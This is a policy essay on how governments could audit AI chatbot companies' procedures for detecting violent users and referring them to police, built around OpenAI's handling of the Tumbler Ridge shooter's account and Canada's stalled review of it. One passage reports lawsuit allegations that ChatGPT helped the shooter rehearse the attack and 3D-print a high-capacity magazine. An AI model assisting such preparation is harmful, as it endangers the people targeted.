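# Auditing AI companies' safety protocols: the capacity governments need

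## Detection, escalation and referral at AI companies, and Canada's review of OpenAI

Companies that run AI chatbots look for users who may be preparing to hurt someone. Automated systems scan conversations, employees read some of the flagged ones, and occasionally the company closes an account or contacts the police. The company's safety protocol is the set of written rules and working procedures for this work. An audit of the protocol checks the company's systems and conduct against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor can verify.

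Governments have little experience auditing AI companies' safety protocols. In Canada, the need for such an audit became a national issue in February 2026, after a user whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT eight months earlier killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had considered telling the police about the user but decided not to. The federal government then asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine the company's procedures. By early December 2026, the institute appeared to have published nothing about those procedures.

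No Canadian statute specified what OpenAI should have done. Banks must report transactions that they link to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. But AI companies, as Giansante argued in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, decide for themselves when to call the police and face no penalty for deciding badly. A government that audits these decisions therefore has no legal standard to apply.

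### One conversation, step by step

Companies differ in how they organise detection and publish little about it. The outline of OpenAI's procedure is public, mainly because O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. To see how such a procedure works, suppose a user spends several evenings describing an armed attack on a former workplace to a chatbot.

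Whether anything happens next depends on the usage policy, which lists what users may not do with the product. The policy expresses the company's judgement about acceptable use as categories, such as violent activities, that every later step uses. Narrowing a category leaves some dangerous conversations outside the system, but widening it brings in novelists, gamers and people describing violence they have suffered.

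The conversation then passes through the harm-detection system, the automated classifiers and rules that flag conversations or accounts for possible harm. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. It scores the user's messages, perhaps along with the chatbot's replies and the account's history, and the system raises a flag when the score exceeds a cut-off that the company has chosen. The system can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. For any given classifier, a lower cut-off means fewer misses and more false alarms. The workplace conversation is also difficult to classify because each message may look mild by itself, so a classifier that scores messages one at a time can overlook a pattern that builds over days.

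False alarms become a practical problem at the scale of a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each week, it would send the conversations of 90,000 harmless people to review. The share of users who are truly dangerous (the base rate) is almost certainly much lower than one in 10,000, so even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms.

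Triage sorts these flags into a queue by urgency and may close some cases without anyone reading them. An urgent case can be placed too low in the queue, or closed because an automated rule classified it as trivial.

A human reviewer receives the flagged conversation, ideally with the rest of the account's history. At OpenAI, O'Leary wrote, reviewers determine whether the user broke the usage policy and whether the account warrants a report to the police. The answers can differ, since plenty of conduct breaks a chatbot's rules without endangering anyone. Reviewers can go wrong because they see only part of the exchange or lack the language or local knowledge to judge it. Two competent reviewers may also disagree about whether a passage is fantasy or rehearsal. Reviewers pass hard cases to more senior staff, a step called escalation, but the senior staff may decide from a summary without reading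 the conversation.

If the reviewer finds a violation, the company can close the account. That does not stop the user from doing whatever they intended, and the company can no longer see what the user writes next.

A referral is a company's own decision to report a user to the police or an emergency service, as distinct from answering a warrant. The people who make this decision compare the case file with the referral threshold, the test that a case must meet. They may have set the threshold too high, misapply it, or send the report to the wrong police force. Too low a threshold also does harm. OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a family, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). A decision not to report a user is the hardest for a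 government to check, because it leaves no trace outside the company.

Banned users can open new accounts, so companies search for returning users. They can compare identifying details from closed accounts, such as e-mail addresses, phone numbers, payment cards or device data, with those from newer accounts. A match leads to another ban or a new review. A user with a new e-mail address and a different phone may not produce a match.

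Losses compound along this chain. Suppose the automated flag, triage, human review and referral decision each passed on 90% of the dangerous cases that reached them, and their errors were independent. Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the dangerous cases would reach the police. The company could truthfully report 90% success at every step even though about a third of the dangerous cases were never referred.

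### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. Some saw her messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

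OpenAI has given two versions of its reason. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not amount to a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The second version is narrower, because a person can pose an imminent risk without typing a plan into a chat. An auditor would want to know which wording staff were working from in June 2025.

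According to Michigan Public (2026), families who later sued OpenAI claim that its automated system had originally flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may be only the name of a category that covers activity, planning or both. If it described what was in the user's messages, the system had identified planning, which OpenAI's leaders judged to be absent.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after learning of the attack.

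After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it passed that account to the police too. The company already had a system for catching banned users who return, but the order of events suggests that staff found the account through her name instead. O'Leary did not say when she opened the account or whether the classifiers had ever flagged it, so outsiders cannot tell whether one safeguard failed or two.

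Solomon and three other federal ministers met OpenAI representatives on 24 February. Solomon was dissatisfied and told reporters that the ministers "did not hear any substantial new safety protocols" apart from some changes to the company's model (MobileSyrup, 2026). In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, refer distressed users to local helplines, get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence, and be transparent about its reports to police.

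O'Leary explained that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The phrase "imminent and credible risk" remains in the new version, so OpenAI seems to have changed the evidence it requires more than the test itself.

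O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on that revision to "several months ago", which would put at least part of it before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, the June file met them while the attack could still have been prevented, and nobody had rechecked it. Police who received the file in, say, December 2025 would have had some weeks to act on it.

Solomon pressed this point in a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. He said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases and report any that met them to the RCMP. OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this part of the minister's account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In Osman's account, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026), Solomon wanted the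 company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, and Altman told him that the work was already under way. Neither side said publicly whether the promise covered every flagged message or every case that a human had reviewed, which are very different quantities at a company with hundreds of millions of users.

It is uncertain how much a referral in June 2025 would have achieved. British Columbia's government has since asserted in court that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, said more cautiously in February that OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the attack, but that he did not know this for sure. Local police already knew Van Rootselaar, having visited her home several times over mental-health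 concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw her case, or they might only have added it to their existing notes. An audit need not settle this, because it assesses whether the company's procedure was sound given the information available at the time.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot activity to police could harm privacy. He said people would hesitate to let Google monitor and report on their e-mail, and he saw no significant difference with chatbots. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike e-mail, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is more about how a chatbot should respond than about who should read the conversation, so it does not resolve Geist's concern. An auditor who counts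 only the attacks a company missed will push it towards reporting too many people.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's review

Accounts differ on what the government asked the institute to do. According to BetaKit, OpenAI was to write a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators, and Solomon would ask the institute to examine that report and advise his office. Osman described a request to assess the company's new safety protocols. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, reported that the institute was examining the company's model. Reviewing a company's report requires no access to the company, while a study of the model would leave out the reviewers, the leaders and the threshold. None of the three accounts includes a request to reconstruct what happened in June 2025.

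At a Liberal Party convention in Montreal on 10 April 2026, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols". He said it was working on a report and that "we will get accountability."

Twenty days later, however, and more than nine weeks after the first meeting with the company, he told reporters that the process was not finished and that the institute was still "working now on the parameters of exactly what they're going to get", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. He indicated that the talks included negotiations over sensitive information about algorithms, and said the two sides were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". He also said ministers did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold".

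No public source explains what "all protocols" covered in the earlier announcement. The phrase could mean only the written policies, or also the reviewers' guidance and the classifier cut-offs, or the case records as well. It most naturally means documents. An auditor can learn from documents how reviewers are supposed to handle cases, but needs the cases themselves to check how reviewers handled them.

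The Canadian AI Safety Institute seems not to have published its report on OpenAI, and there is no public sign of whether it has finished one. In July 2026 the institute's web page listed a blog post, dated 8 July, on what information AI evaluators should share about their results, but no document on OpenAI. The page describes a research organisation that funds outside experts, tests models jointly with foreign counterparts and offers guidance to developers and the public. The functions it lists do not include a power to compel companies.

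Another federal body, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, has publicly announced the findings of a joint investigation into ChatGPT. It concluded that OpenAI's initial training of the chatbot did not respect Canadian privacy laws. The investigation dealt with the collection and use of personal information, not police referrals, but the commissioner had stronger footing than the institute. The commissioner was applying a statute, had investigative powers and was expected to report findings, while the institute had a minister's request and whatever OpenAI agreed to hand over.

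Some of the evidence has begun to emerge through the American courts. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April. In September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued, accusing the company's executives of putting its image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said at the time that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

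OpenAI has asked the court to send the lawsuits to Canada. It argues that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Canadian authorities have the reverse problem because the people who made the June 2025 decision work for a company based in San Francisco.

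OpenAI then lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describes documents that plaintiffs in the lawsuit filed on 8 December, alleging that Van Rootselaar had played out the school attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT and that the chatbot had helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine. An audit of the detection chain would benefit from knowing which of those exchanges the classifiers flagged, what the reviewers saw of them, and how many took place after the ban.

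### Audit, model evaluation, inspection and supervision

Public discussion of the Canadian review has run together several activities that need different powers and different people.

- An audit compares a company's systems and conduct with stated criteria. Applied to June 2025, it would ask whether OpenAI's staff followed the protocol (conformity) and whether the protocol was good enough (adequacy).
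- A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators could find out whether ChatGPT helps a user to plan a shooting. They would learn nothing from the model about why the company's leaders declined to call the police.
- An inspection is an official's use of legal power to enter premises, examine records or question staff. An inspector could demand the notes of the staff debate and interview the dozen or so people who took part.
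- Supervision is a regulator's continuing oversight of a company, and single audits form part of it. A supervisor who learned that OpenAI was loosening its referral criteria could have asked at once what would happen to the old cases.

The people closest to the case disagree about whether the staff failed to follow the protocol or the protocol itself was inadequate. On OpenAI's account, the staff applied the threshold and the case fell short of it. The company then changed its criteria, which amounts to an admission that the old ones were inadequate. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called the episode "fundamentally a human error", and Solomon too stressed that the technology had flagged the case and that human assessors had chosen not to take it to the police. If OpenAI is right, the remedy is a better rule, but if the ministers are right, the same people might reach the same result under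 a better rule. The remedy would then lie in training, second opinions, or limits on senior managers' power to turn down a referral that their specialists recommend. The record of the internal debate would probably show whether the employees who wanted to call the police thought the case met the threshold or thought the threshold was wrong.

Auditors distinguish between design effectiveness, which means that a procedure would work if people followed it, and operating effectiveness, which means that it did work over a period. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account under its new protocol is a claim about design, and a weak one, because anyone rereading that file in February 2026 already knew the outcome. Evidence of operating effectiveness would have to come from a series of later cases, including those the company decided not to refer.

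Most outside scrutiny of AI companies so far has focused on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, commits the developer to testing for them, and sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. A company can have an excellent framework and a poor referral procedure, because the framework covers what anyone might do with a model, while a protocol for dangerous users deals with a particular person and conversation. The model involved may be quite ordinary, since the shooting feared in June 2025 needed no advanced AI.

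The two overlap in practice. A developer that promises to keep its model from helping with a biological weapon will rely partly on classifiers, reviewers and bans, and an official with the right to examine one set of records would often need the same right for the other. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This shows that a company can let outsiders work on its premises. However, these assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation, and their stated subject is the models and the controls around them, not decisions about whether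 to call the police.

### Technical, legal and institutional capacity

Canada's difficulties with the review point to the kinds of capacity that a government needs.

Technical capacity is the ability to understand and test the systems. Someone on the government's side has to know what a classifier's cut-off does, how to estimate the number of cases it misses, and which records to check to see whether a queue was too long. The Canadian institute can draw on some of this knowledge through the National Research Council and the academics it funds. Its expertise is mostly in how AI models behave, though, and reviewing a referral decision also requires people who have assessed threats of violence or audited a compliance department.

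Legal capacity is the authority to obtain evidence and act on it. Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to a meeting and warned them that all options were on the table, and the company responded with commitments within days. Such pressure works best while a tragedy is in the news. It did not produce a settled list of what the institute would see, and at the end of April the government had yet to decide whether its promised online harms bill would cover chatbots. Solomon explained the delay by saying that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". That position is reasonable, but it left the government dependent on OpenAI's consent for the information it wanted before deciding how to regulate such companies.

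Institutional capacity means the mandate, staff, money and independence a body needs to do this work repeatedly and report what it finds. The institute is part of the federal industry department, and its research programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Its advice on OpenAI was to go to the office of Solomon, the minister who also leads the country's AI strategy and calls AI an "enormous opportunity". No published rule requires the institute to finish a report by a given date or the minister to release it, though Solomon may well want a frank one.

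## What a safety protocol is judged against

Before reaching a finding, an auditor needs a criterion, a statement of what the company should have done. Geist wrote in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that OpenAI should be judged "based on its processes and whether it properly adhered to them". Adherence, or conformity, is easier to check because the company's own protocol supplies the criterion. Judging adequacy, meaning whether the protocol is good enough, requires a criterion from outside the protocol.

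An auditor who checked only conformity would pass a company that followed a poor protocol. If a protocol allowed referral only when a user named a victim, a weapon and a date, staff could apply it perfectly and refer almost nobody. Reviewers can also follow a protocol and miss a dangerous user because that user's conversations never reach them. The terms of ChatGPT's corporate plans largely keep users' conversations from OpenAI, according to Mother Jones (2026), and a source in the AI industry called this "a total blind spot". Those plans had more than nine million users.

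Criteria for judging a safety protocol could come from the company itself, from a statute, from the professionals who assess threats of violence, or from bodies that write technical and audit standards. These criteria lead to different verdicts on the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. Any verdict is provisional, because public descriptions of Van Rootselaar's conversations do not separate her two accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the conversations contained talk of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, hopes of notoriety, and graphic images of violence and self-harm. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the reviewers could see that June.

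### The company's own protocol

OpenAI's referral threshold has been worded in three ways. O'Leary's wording is "credible and imminent planning", and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes "imminent and credible risk". OpenAI published the third in a policy summary in August 2025, two months after the ban, writing that if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, "we may refer it to law enforcement". Read literally, "may" lets staff refer nobody, so an auditor cannot find that they breached the rule, whether or not they made a referral.

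OpenAI says the June decision followed the protocol. The lawsuits filed in September dispute how the company reached it. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, NPR's Shannon Bond reported. OpenAI denies this. In the August 2025 summary, trained human reviewers determine whether a threat is imminent. If the June protocol also gave them that decision and the allegation is true, the company broke its own procedure, even if the global affairs team understood the threshold well.

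The June decision was wrong under OpenAI's revised, looser criteria. But OpenAI could tighten them again, perhaps after complaints about needless police visits. An auditor who did not question the protocol would have to accept both versions.

### A statutory duty

No statute set a threshold for OpenAI in June 2025. Bill C-34, which a House of Commons committee was studying in November 2026, would set a general duty. According to the Parliament of Canada's summary, companies would have to take "measures that are adequate to mitigate the risk" of users' exposure to harmful content. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this duty as covering chatbots as well as social media.

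The bill's wording fits the June decision badly. The blogger arcanistzed notes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill has two "adequate measures" duties for chatbots, one covering harmful content that the service communicates to a user and the other covering the chatbot's own harmful behaviour. Both concern what the chatbot does, whereas OpenAI's leaders were deciding what to do about a user. An auditor applying these duties might fault OpenAI for violent material that ChatGPT produced but could make no finding about the decision about whether to notify the police. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, operators would have to describe any protocols they have for police referrals and disclose how often they notify the police. A company could meet that requirement with almost any threshold for referral.

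"Adequate" also describes a set of measures across many cases, so one missed or caught attacker does not show whether the measures were adequate. Someone has to decide how many misses are too many. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist. Leaving details to a regulator lets it update them as chatbots change. Until it sets them, however, an auditor who declares a protocol adequate is mostly applying a personal standard.

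### Professional practice and the duty to protect

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Teams with mental-health and police expertise gather information from several sources, estimate the danger and decide how to intervene. They want to know whether someone poses a threat, which is different from whether the person has made one. One sign they look for is "leakage", when someone reveals violent or suicidal intentions to others before acting. Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in the field, one of whom said they had seen about half a dozen recent cases in which chatbots had fed people's violent thinking.

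By this standard, OpenAI probably closed the June case too early. Besides the police visits to her home, Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and she had left school. An assessment team could have learned much of this within days. OpenAI's reviewers probably knew only what she had typed, and had no way to learn more without telling someone outside the company.

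Professional practice therefore supports having outside specialists review a worrying file as a step between a ban and a police report. Giansante mentions talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. The drawback is that more strangers would read private conversations, most of them harmless. Professional practice is also a less precise audit criterion than a written rule, because two experienced assessors can judge the same file differently.

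The best-known legal version of a professional standard comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. Her parents sued, and California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously endangers. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or if a competent member of the profession would have recognised it.

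That second condition matters for the June account because O'Leary's defence is that OpenAI "did not identify" credible and imminent planning. Under a Tarasoff-style duty, an auditor would also ask whether competent reviewers would have identified it. A ban would count for little in the company's favour, because it does not protect anyone from the user.

The analogy has limits because a therapist has met and treated the patient, while a chatbot company has only text from a stranger. The therapist in Tarasoff could also have identified the victim, and California's legislature later tied therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. No public evidence shows that Van Rootselaar had named anyone by June 2025. OpenAI therefore might not have had a Tarasoff duty, even if threat assessors thought it had handled the case badly.

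### Technical standards and audit standards boards

A technical standard could set measurable requirements, such as the share of test cases a classifier must catch or how quickly a person must open an urgent flag. OpenAI might have done well against such a standard in June 2025, since its system flagged the account and about a dozen employees discussed it. Any failure came in the decision that followed, which is hard to measure.

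Audit standards cover how auditors should work. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose standing bodies that would write and keep revising these standards, with developers, regulators, the public and people harmed by AI all taking part. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, pointing out that ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways people could use it changed completely in less than a year. They also think it unacceptable for a business to set the standards that others use to audit it.

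Two of their recommendations are relevant to OpenAI. They want auditors to examine a company's governance and culture as well as its product, and note that crewed spaceflight programmes restructured management to give lower-level staff more power to veto decisions. At OpenAI, an auditor would ask whether the employees who wanted to call the police had any way to insist. Auditors should also report failures that a company has already fixed, so an audit would still include the June decision even though OpenAI has new criteria.

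A board of this kind would still not say whether OpenAI should have made the call. Manheim and colleagues compare the auditor to an accountant who finds that a firm's debts exceed its assets. The firm has not failed its audit, because the accountant's task was to establish the facts. Regulators and lawmakers decide what companies must do. Companies could also come to dominate these boards, a risk the proposal acknowledges for rule-writing bodies in other industries. Developers would need a seat because they understand the systems, and they would have more staff and money for the work than most other members.

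### "Credible and imminent" or "reasonable grounds to suspect"

OpenAI's phrase requires the danger to be both credible, meaning more than fantasy or bluster, and imminent. Canadian banks, by contrast, report a transaction when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. Canadian courts treat reasonable suspicion as a reasonable possibility, which is less than a probability, but they require objective facts to support it. The banks' test does not require the danger to be imminent.

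Timing could have decided the June case. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew the date in advance might have hesitated to call the danger imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers to a house that night, but it works poorly when someone prepares over months and an early conversation with police or a doctor may do the most good.

The word "imminent" is flexible. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about a psychiatrist who wanted to disclose what a dangerous man had told him in confidence, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a threat could be imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even if that urgency related to some future time. An auditor would therefore need to see the guidance OpenAI gave its reviewers, because the threshold alone does not show how they understood it.

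The June account would very probably have met a suspicion test. A classifier had flagged several days of scenarios involving gun violence, and some of the employees who discussed them saw them as a sign of possible real violence. But a legislator who adopted the banks' test would have to state what the company must suspect. Describing an attack to a chatbot is not usually a crime, so the rule might refer to suspected preparation for serious violence. Some novelists and gamers would also come under suspicion, at least until someone enquired further.

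### The dispute over mandatory reporting

Each AI company currently sets its own threshold, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called unacceptable. Giansante bases the case for a legal duty largely on incentives, arguing that a company that faces no penalty for staying silent will tend to stay silent, and that its promises to do better are no substitute for an enforceable rule. An anonymous source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the June ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. This is an opinion about motive, which OpenAI's internal records could support or refute.

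Geist objects to a reporting duty because he expects the same disclosure standard to spread beyond chatbots. Technology companies handle almost everything people write, including e-mails, text messages and stored documents. He argues that low thresholds would expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. He would first require companies to publish their full safety policies, including their standards for escalation, and to publish each year how many users they reported to the authorities.

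Others share parts of this view. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil-liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police often mishandle the reports they receive. An Epoch Times opinion article on Bill C-34 warns that unclear duties, combined with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to report too much. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want chatbots regulated immediately, with mandatory risk assessments and an independent enforcer. But they caution against starting with police reporting, which raises constitutional and privacy concerns and draws attention away from how companies design their products.

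Supporters of a reporting duty can answer the point about scope by drafting the duty narrowly. Parliament could require companies to report dangerous cases that their reviewers have already found, without requiring them to search for more. Canada's law on child sexual abuse material online works roughly this way. But a company could then reduce its obligations by looking for fewer cases, and a rule against that would bring back the compulsory monitoring that Geist fears. I don't see a way to draft the duty that avoids both problems.

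 Drafters would have to choose which of the two to accept.

Transparency also doesn't guarantee that a company will report an account promptly. OpenAI published an outline of its threshold in August 2025 but did not report the banned account for another six months. Geist proposes more than an outline, and he accepts that government should help develop uniform requirements if the published standards look too strict. He and Giansante both leave room for a common rule, but they disagree about whether to begin with a duty to report and how readily companies should give users' words to the police.

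The Canadian constitution also limits the choice. Under section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Courts would probably apply that test to mandatory reporting, so Parliament could not simply pick the lowest threshold. It would also need evidence of how many people each threshold would affect, most of which the companies hold. O'Leary has offered to help the government convene industry and local groups to develop best practices for referrals. Officials have good reason to accept the information without letting the company choose the rule.

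### What an auditor cannot settle

Simple arithmetic separates the factual part of a threshold from the moral part. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, *B* the average harm that a referral prevents when the user is dangerous, and *C* the harm that a referral does to a harmless user. A referral does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 1,000 times *C*, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, but if *B* is only 50 times *C*, the threshold rises to about 2%.

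An auditor can estimate *p*, but only roughly because attacks are so rare. They can also find out what police do with referrals and what happens to the people police visit. But an audit can't establish how many frightening visits to innocent people are worth one prevented attack, so two people could agree on every fact about the June account and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have reported it.

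In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. But suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings, according to Mother Jones. An auditor can check whether reviewers treat signs that a user is suicidal as evidence of danger to others. Legislators should decide whether a suicidal person's privacy should outweigh the chance that a police visit would save them.

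## Testing whether detection and escalation work

OpenAI's handling of the June 2025 account was a single decision. To learn whether a company's procedures work in general, an auditor needs evidence about many cases, including dangerous ones that nobody at the company noticed. Testing a procedure's operating effectiveness takes more effort than testing its design effectiveness because the auditor has to study the cases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that auditors without operational or technical information can assess only the design.

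### Walking through the design

In a walkthrough, an auditor picks a real case and works with the staff who handle each step to follow it from the user's first message to the final decision. The auditor compares what people and software do with what the protocol requires. Walking through a few cases takes only days and can reveal that a required step is never carried out or that reviewers rely on an unwritten rule.

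An auditor has many components to trace. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports, human review and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once, each a version of its chatbot Claude that looks for a particular harm. The auditor has to find out which of these components read a conversation about an attack, which products they cover, and what happens to a flag when the queue is full. The record of the last change to a cut-off is also worth requesting, because it should show who approved the change and what tests supported it.

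Category definitions can affect test results as much as software quality does. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the annotations as unsafe, Google's flagged 1%, and Meta's flagged 28%. About 90% of the Meta model's flags fell into a category for specialised advice, which therapists give routinely. An auditor who compared only the totals might conclude that Meta's model was far better at detecting unsafe content.

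People tend to follow the rules while an auditor is watching, so the auditor can learn little from a walkthrough about how staff normally work. To learn that, the auditor needs to review cases that staff have already closed.

### Sampling closed cases

Suppose a company closed 20,000 flagged cases last year without calling the police. An auditor draws 400 of them at random, and experienced threat assessors reread each one and conclude that the company should have referred 12. The estimated error rate is 12/400, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2% (by Wilson's formula, which suits small percentages). Across all 20,000 cases, that implies about 600 wrongly closed cases, with a plausible range of 340 to 1,040.

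The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the assessors wrongly object to 1% of the properly closed cases, about four of their 12 objections are mistakes. The auditor could also ask for two verdicts on each file, one based on the company's protocol and one on professional judgement, and report separate error rates for conformity and adequacy.

Each file has only a 2% chance of being among the 400, so the sample would probably miss a case like OpenAI's June 2025 file, in which employees wanted to call the police and their leaders refused. Such cases are probably few enough for the auditor to read them all and sample the other files. Flags that software closed without human review need a separate sample, because errors there have a different cause and remedy.

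### Recall, precision and the conversations nobody flagged

Closed cases come only from conversations that somebody or something flagged. To judge the flagging itself, auditors use two measures:

- recall = dangerous conversations flagged ÷ all dangerous conversations
- precision = dangerous conversations flagged ÷ all conversations flagged

Medical researchers call recall sensitivity. They pair it with specificity, the share of harmless cases that a test correctly leaves alone.

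In another invented example, people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 100 of these contain real threats. The classifier catches 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 100,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 100,090 flags, of which 90 are real. Precision is 0.09%, and reviewers read about 1,100 flagged conversations for every real threat they find.

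The company's reviewers look at the flags anyway, so the auditor can start estimating precision from their records. Recall is much harder to estimate because the ten threats the classifier missed are somewhere among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding a threat. Even if the classifier had missed a hundred threats, the auditor would almost certainly find none.

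Finding none does support a weak conclusion. If a fraction *p* of the conversations are dangerous, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After reading 10,000 harmless conversations, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 were dangerous, but there could still be about 30,000 missed threats. To bound the rate at one in ten million, the true rate in this example, the auditor would have to read about 30 million conversations and find no threats. At a minute each, that would take 500,000 hours. A sample that large would also contain about three of the missed threats, so the auditor would probably find at least one.

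Random sampling works better for dangers that are more common. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The share is higher on a chatbot built for mental health.

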